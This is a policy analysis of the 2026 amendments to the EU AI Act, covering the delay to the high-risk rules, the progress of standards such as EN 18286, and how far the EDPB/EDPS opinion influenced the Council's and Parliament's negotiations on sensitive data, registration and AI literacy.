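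Rejected applicants can still use the GDPR and discrimination law, which the delay does not affect. Both mostly help people who suspect something went wrong, but few applicants ever see how a tool scored them compared with others. The high-risk rules are meant to catch faults before anyone has to complain.

A postponement can also weaken the next deadline. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to, and others may conclude that waiting is safer. The legislators seem to have seen this danger, because in recital 40 they told the Commission to have support measures ready in good time to avoid further delays. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to back full enforcement in November 2026.

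Some critics who want lighter rules were not satisfied either. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), she argues that the Act's problems lie mostly in its design and that new dates do not fix them. The standards are meant to work across fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that suits one may be almost meaningless for another. Companies whose products fall under several EU laws also need notified bodies that are competent in all of them, and such bodies are scarce. A provider that was waiting for a standard in 2026 may not have one by the new deadline.

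Raposo also rejects the idea that complicated rules necessarily protect people better, because uncertainty favours companies with enough lawyers, money and time to deal with it. The Good Lobby (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for fairer access to policymaking, suggests that the amendments may have made the rules even more complicated.

The extra time can help more than the criticism suggests, because standards are missing partly for lack of time, and experts can finish them. Later dates alone solve nothing, as critics say, but the legislators also made other changes. A body that wants to check products under several laws can now make a single application for designation where those laws provide for one. The Commission must publish guidance by 1 August 2027 on how to combine the AI Act's requirements with those of other product laws, and by 2 September 2027 on how providers should monitor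 their systems after sale. Neither the extra time nor these changes will help if a general standard turns out to be too vague for a hospital or a school.

### Standards and authorities in late 2026

By early December 2026, the AI Act had one harmonised standard. EN 18286 sets out how a provider should organise its quality management, for example who is responsible for testing and how the company handles complaints. It does not specify how accurate a hiring tool must be. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the standard a "fundamental step towards regulatory compliance". CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission listed it in the Official Journal, according to the regulatory database Digital Policy Alert.

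The other standards were still in development in October. According to Portail Qualité, the Luxembourg government's website on standards and product quality, the responsible committee has published 18 documents and has 35 unfinished. The published documents include a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, which matter less for the high-risk rules than the unfinished standards on risk management and trustworthiness.

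The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, has at least reached public comment, which in Germany ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to the national standards body, DIN (2026). EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long the remaining steps may take. CEN and CENELEC were about to open its comment stage in late October 2025, and it gained legal effect just under a year later. At the same pace, the risk management standard would be ready around the end of August 2027. Providers of Annex III systems would then have about three months to apply it, which is very little time for a company that has to change how it designs and tests a product.

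To speed up the development of standards, CEN and CENELEC can skip the final formal vote if the comment stage has a positive result, under exceptional measures described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They would then deal with the comments in the next version. Companies get a standard sooner, but it may contain faults that experts have already pointed out, and they may have to adapt again when the next version appears.

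Speed can also make it harder for outsiders to follow the work on standards. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If a standard defines an acceptable error rate for a high-risk system such as a hiring tool, the experts who draft it help to decide how many qualified applicants the tool may lawfully reject.

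Progress on national authorities is harder to measure. EUbusiness reported that these authorities and the Commission began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, but that does not show that every country has an authority with enough staff. The amending Regulation, which had come into force only a week earlier, cites the late establishment of these authorities as one reason for the delay.

Notified bodies that already check products such as medical devices under the laws in Section A of Annex I may, under certain conditions, also assess the AI in those products from 27 July 2026 until 27 January 2028. To continue after that, they will need a designation under the AI Act. The deadline falls about six months before the high-risk rules start to apply to those products, when manufacturers are likely to need notified bodies most.

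## How the opinion figured in the negotiations

The final law agrees with the opinion on several points, but the legislators might have made the same changes without it, since governments had raised most of the same concerns weeks before the opinion. The best evidence of influence is a note for national officials dated 23 January 2026, three days after the EDPB and EDPS adopted the opinion. In it, the government chairing the Council's work described two of its changes to the Commission's text as "aligned with the opinion of EDPS/EDPB", so negotiators had read the opinion and were using it to argue for their changes.

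### From the proposal to the final votes

Parliament and the Council each had to agree on a position, known as a mandate, before they could negotiate a common text. The presidency leads this work in the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Cyprus held the presidency in the first half of 2026 and wrote a series of compromise texts, which national officials commented on until enough governments agreed.

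| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
| 15 December and 9 January | The Commission answers questions from national officials |
| 20 January 2026 | The EDPB and EDPS adopt their opinion |
| 22 January | First compromise text (the "January text") |
| 9 February | Draft report in Parliament |
| 12 February | Second compromise text (the "February text") |
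| 6 March | The presidency explains a third compromise text |
| 13 March | The Council adopts its mandate |
| 18 March | Parliament's position |
| Late April | An expected agreement fails to materialise |
| 7 May | Parliament and the Council reach a deal |
| 13 May | The member states' ambassadors approve it |
| 16 June | Parliament approves it |
| 29 June | The Council approves it |

Niestadt gives the dates of the Council's mandate, the deal and Parliament's vote. The dates for Parliament's draft report and position come from Mondaq, a legal news site, and are less certain. Mondaq's timeline dates the February text to 28 January, two weeks before the date on the document itself.

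Sources also differ on the date of the deal. The Council's letter to Parliament gives 6 May, but Table.Media reports that negotiators finished shortly after 4 a.m. on 7 May, which probably explains the difference.

*Digital omnibus on AI agreement*, an overview by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, attributes the April delay to disagreements over Annex I, the list of product safety laws. The delay had little to do with the opinion, since strict necessity, registration and AI literacy do not seem to have kept the two sides from agreeing.

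### What governments asked before the opinion

Fourteen governments had commented in writing by 5 December 2025, more than six weeks before the opinion. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus and Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2025) compiles these comments, including those from Germany, Spain, Italy and the Netherlands. The Commission's slides from the two meetings that followed show what worried the officials, but not who asked which question.

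Officials asked why the Commission had replaced "strictly necessary" with "necessary" for sensitive data. The Commission answered on 15 December, in slides circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), that the new wording matched the GDPR and that strong safeguards remained. Asked which uses the wider permission would cover, the Commission mentioned customer-service chatbots, content moderation and recommender systems. Governments therefore already had three examples when the EDPB and EDPS complained in January that examples were lacking.

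On registration, officials asked how authorities could check that a provider had exempted its system correctly, and how to stop providers from abusing the exemption. The Commission pointed to the provider's documentation, the authorities' power to overrule an exemption and the right of anyone to complain. At the January meeting, officials asked whether the Commission had looked for a way to cut the burden while keeping systems traceable, and whether it could prepare a legally binding template for the provider's documentation. In its slides of 9 January, the Commission defended deleting the registration duty as "proportionate and balanced" and added that the deletion would protect providers of exempted systems from liability for failing to register. That benefit is trivial, since repealing any duty removes liability for breaching it.

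Officials also asked whether the Commission had considered a milder change to the AI literacy duty, such as ruling out sanctions. The Commission replied that a duty without sanctions would probably have undermined its objective. MLex's *EU Commission defends key policy choices in planned AI law amendments* (2026), published six days before the authorities adopted their opinion, presents these answers as a response to member states' key concerns.

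Officials may have asked these questions only to collect arguments for colleagues at home rather than to demand changes. Still, governments were already paying attention to these three subjects, so the EDPB and EDPS at most strengthened existing doubts.

### What the presidency changed in January

According to an Austrian parliamentary record, the Council's secretariat created the January text on 22 January, two days after the authorities adopted the opinion and one day after they published it. The presidency had restored the strict necessity requirement and the registration duty, and replaced the movable start date for the high-risk rules with fixed dates.

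The presidency explained its changes article by article in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026), the note of 23 January. It mentioned the opinion in connection with Articles 4a and 77. In Article 4a, it had restored the strict necessity standard and clarified that the same safeguards apply to systems that are not high-risk. In Article 77, it had made clear that the new procedure for requesting documents leaves fundamental rights bodies' existing powers intact.

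"Aligned with" indicates agreement and doesn't show that the opinion caused the changes. The presidency evidently expected the opinion to have some influence on governments, or it would have had little reason to mention it. But two days is a short time to decide on and draft so many changes, so the presidency probably had much of the text ready, although it may have known the authorities' views before they published them. Agence Europe's *EU Council puts brakes on Commission’s ambitions to simplify AI Act* reports that the presidency based the draft on feedback from member states.

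The change to Article 77 had an even clearer precedent. On 9 January, the Commission had told officials that fundamental rights bodies would keep their independence and existing powers, and had noted that this was already in a recital of the original AI Act. The presidency turned this agreed principle into a binding provision, perhaps prompted by the opinion.

The presidency did not mention the opinion when it explained why it had restored registration. In the same draft, it cut the provider's reasons and the list of member states from the registration form. The removal of the reasons suggests that the presidency was not simply following the authorities' advice.

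On other subjects, the presidency went against the opinion. It kept the Commission's plan to encourage companies to promote AI literacy instead of requiring them to. It also removed a requirement the authorities had welcomed, that national sandboxes cooperate across borders.

| Change | First draft to contain it | Earlier discussion | Did the presidency cite the opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict necessity restored | January text | Officials' question, answered on 15 December | Yes |
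| Existing powers protected in Article 77 | January text | Commission's assurance of 9 January | Yes |
| Registration kept, with a shorter form | January text | Officials' questions, answered on 15 December and 9 January | No |
| AI literacy duty kept for companies, in a weaker form | Parliament's mandate | Officials' question, answered on 9 January | Not applicable: the Council's mandate did not contain it |

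How likely is it, then, that the opinion made the difference on strict necessity? Let p₁ be the probability that the presidency would restore the word "strictly" after reading the opinion, and p₀ the probability that it would have done so anyway. If the opinion could only make this more likely, the chance that it was decisive, given that the word came back, is

(p₁ − p₀)/p₁.

This is about 22% if p₁ is 90% and p₀ is 70%, but about 67% if p₀ is only 30%. These figures are invented, but they show that the answer depends mostly on what the presidency would have done without the opinion. The officials' question in December and the governments' reactions to the January text both suggest that p₀ was fairly high.

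### Strict necessity after January

Governments' comments on the January text ran to 226 pages, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*. Only Sweden fully supported the Commission's version of Article 4a. Several governments wanted to go further than the presidency. Austria found the meaning of strict necessity too vague, Latvia asked for better security measures, and Portugal wanted organisations to consult their national data protection authority each time they used the exception. The EDPB and EDPS had not asked for this requirement, although it would have addressed a later criticism of Article 4a, that regulators may never learn that a test took place.

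The looser wording had so little support that the presidency would have found it hard to keep, whatever the authorities advised. None of the 21 governments that replied to the February text cited the opinion in their comments on the text's recitals. The opinion could still have influenced them, because they wrote their comments after its publication and some officials had presumably read it.

The presidency briefly came closer to the authorities' request for a "sufficiently serious" threshold. In the recitals of the February text, it wrote that organisations would probably have good reason to use the permission less often for systems that are not high-risk, because those systems pose lower risks. The sentence set no condition, but it could have helped a data protection authority argue that a trivial bias does not justify collecting sensitive data. The text that Parliament and the Council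 agreed in May does not include it.

In March, the presidency added examples of systems that are not high-risk but could harm people because of a protected characteristic. *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), the Council of the EU's note on the third compromise text, announces these examples and describes them as further justification for widening the permission. They are very close in substance and purpose to what the EDPB and EDPS had requested, so the joint opinion may have influenced the text without being credited. But the two authorities were not the only ones to ask, since officials had also requested possible uses in December.

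The opinion's influence on Parliament's text is harder to trace. A four-column table from 8 May sets the Commission's proposal beside Parliament's and the Council's mandates and the draft agreement. Parliament's recital on sensitive data shares whole phrases with the presidency's February text, including that providers may use such data "in certain exceptional cases and subject to strict safeguards". Evidently, drafters for one institution had seen the other's work, or both had used the same source. If the opinion influenced the presidency in January, it could therefore have indirectly affected Parliament's text.

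### Registration and the small savings

According to Agence Europe, most governments wanted to restore a simpler registration duty, and only France openly favoured abolishing registration. In its comments on the February text, Ireland welcomed the duty's return but objected to part of the shorter form, arguing that a national authority needs to know whether a system is in use in its country. Sweden, by contrast, proposed that providers should not even have to document why their systems are exempt. The presidency's compromise became law despite both objections.

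The authorities' argument that the savings were negligible could have helped, but officials could draw the same conclusion without it. The estimate behind the argument was already in the Commission's staff working document, and officials had asked about the savings in December.

The small savings from ending registration also help to explain why the Council immediately accepted the authorities' request to keep it but not their request to keep the AI literacy duty. The Commission expected removing the literacy duty to save companies about 1,500 times as much. Cost cannot explain everything, however, since the Commission never estimated the savings from the looser test for sensitive data.

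### How the AI literacy duty came back

Parliament's and the Council's starting positions differed most clearly on AI literacy. In January, the presidency kept the Commission's approach, with an added role for the AI Board. In February, it added a reminder that providers and deployers of high-risk systems still had separate training duties, as its note on that draft explains (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)*, 2026), but it did not restore a general duty for companies.

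Governments disagreed about whether companies should remain responsible for AI literacy. Agence Europe lists Malta, Belgium, Spain and France among those that initially wanted companies to keep primary responsibility. In February, Estonia proposed wording that would have required providers and deployers to take measures, and Slovenia wrote that public support should not replace "clear and binding obligations". Germany argued that the existing duty had caused too much uncertainty for businesses and preferred a recital on the importance of AI literacy. By then, Spain no longer objected to the presidency's text. The Council's mandate kept the approach of encouraging companies to act rather than requiring them to.

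Parliament wanted to require providers and deployers to support their staff's AI literacy. In the May agreement, the negotiators combined this duty with the Council's idea that the AI Board should recommend common objectives. Parliament was therefore the main reason the agreement included a duty for companies, as the EDPB and EDPS had wanted.

Parliament agreed with the EDPB and EDPS on who should have the duty, and it also wanted the Commission to issue guidance on it, as they had suggested. But it disagreed with them on how strict the duty should be and did not adopt their main recommendation, which was to leave the duty as it was. The final law's reasoning against "stringent obligations" comes from Parliament's version of the recital.

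A smaller change attributed to Parliament in the same table would give small mid-caps the concessions for small companies only "where appropriate". The authorities might have welcomed this change because it partly addresses their concern about using company size as a guide to risk, but the table doesn't give Parliament's reasons for it.

### Pressure from outside and the August deadline

Civil society groups were making similar demands. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, urged governments in 2025 to resist the Commission's plans. In its letter *Digital Omnibus proposals keep protections under GDPR and uphold the AI Act* (2025), it said it was also sending detailed comments to the national officials in the working party. A delegation that opposed the looser rules in January could have taken its arguments from BEUC, its own ministry or the opinion, and the drafts would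 not show which.

The legislators were also short of time. The rules for Annex III systems would have started to apply on the original date, 2 August 2026, unless an agreement was in force by then. The law firm Lewis Silkin expected rapid negotiations for this reason in its 1 April update, *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and noted that Cyprus wanted a deal by April or May. In February, Finland had warned that adding topics, such as new bans, would push adoption closer to August.

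The deadline can help explain why Parliament and the Council accepted a weaker literacy duty in May, since neither had time for a long dispute over staff training. It explains the January changes less well, because accepting the Commission's text unchanged would have been quicker if governments had been willing. But most of them wanted the registration requirement back, so restoring it early was probably the fastest way to a majority in the Council.

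These explanations are compatible. Most likely, governments already disliked parts of the proposal, and the opinion gave them an authoritative argument for changing it. Such influence is modest, but it can matter when a presidency has to persuade hesitant governments within a few weeks. There is no similar evidence of influence on registration, where the presidency did not cite the opinion, or on AI literacy, where it rejected the authorities' advice.

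### What recital 47 shows

Recital 47 records the consultation of the two authorities and their joint opinion. In its January note, the presidency called the passage a "standard recital", so its inclusion does not by itself show that the legislators acted on the authorities' advice.

Recital 47 records that the Commission carried out a consultation that EU law required, which makes the Regulation harder to challenge on procedural grounds. It also confirms that the legislators knew about the opinion, but its wording would have been the same if they had rejected every recommendation.

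The opinion's influence is more likely to show in the recitals that give reasons for particular changes. In the text agreed in May, the recitals on AI literacy and sensitive data explain the new rules without mentioning the EDPB or the EDPS. The opinion may still have influenced those rules, since legislators seldom credit their advisers in recitals.

### Reactions to the compromise

Several measures that the Commission had defended to governments in December and January did not become law: the looser test for sensitive data, the end of registration, the purely voluntary approach to AI literacy and the movable start date. But companies got the longest delay the Commission had proposed, and the AI Office got most of the new powers proposed for it. The Commission can withdraw a proposal if it thinks the legislators have defeated its purpose. It did not withdraw this one, which suggests it found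 the result acceptable overall.

Germany had hoped for further improvements but decided to approve the deal, Table.Media reported. Euronews' *Imperfect AI Omnibus arrives, all eyes turn to Digital Omnibus* (2026), a commentary apparently written by the Central European AI Chamber, criticises the rules on sandboxes for their limits and for relying too much on "soft measures". The Chamber and 15 other associations had already complained that governments were weakening the wider Digital Omnibus too, and had asked for a balance between data protection and innovation that would give more weight to economic growth.

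Civil society groups objected for nearly the opposite reason. BEUC had suspected from the start that the proposal served large technology companies. Its position paper, *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cited reports that the details mostly met those companies' demands. Even after the safeguards were restored, EDRi and its allies asked Parliament, unsuccessfully, to reject the whole law.
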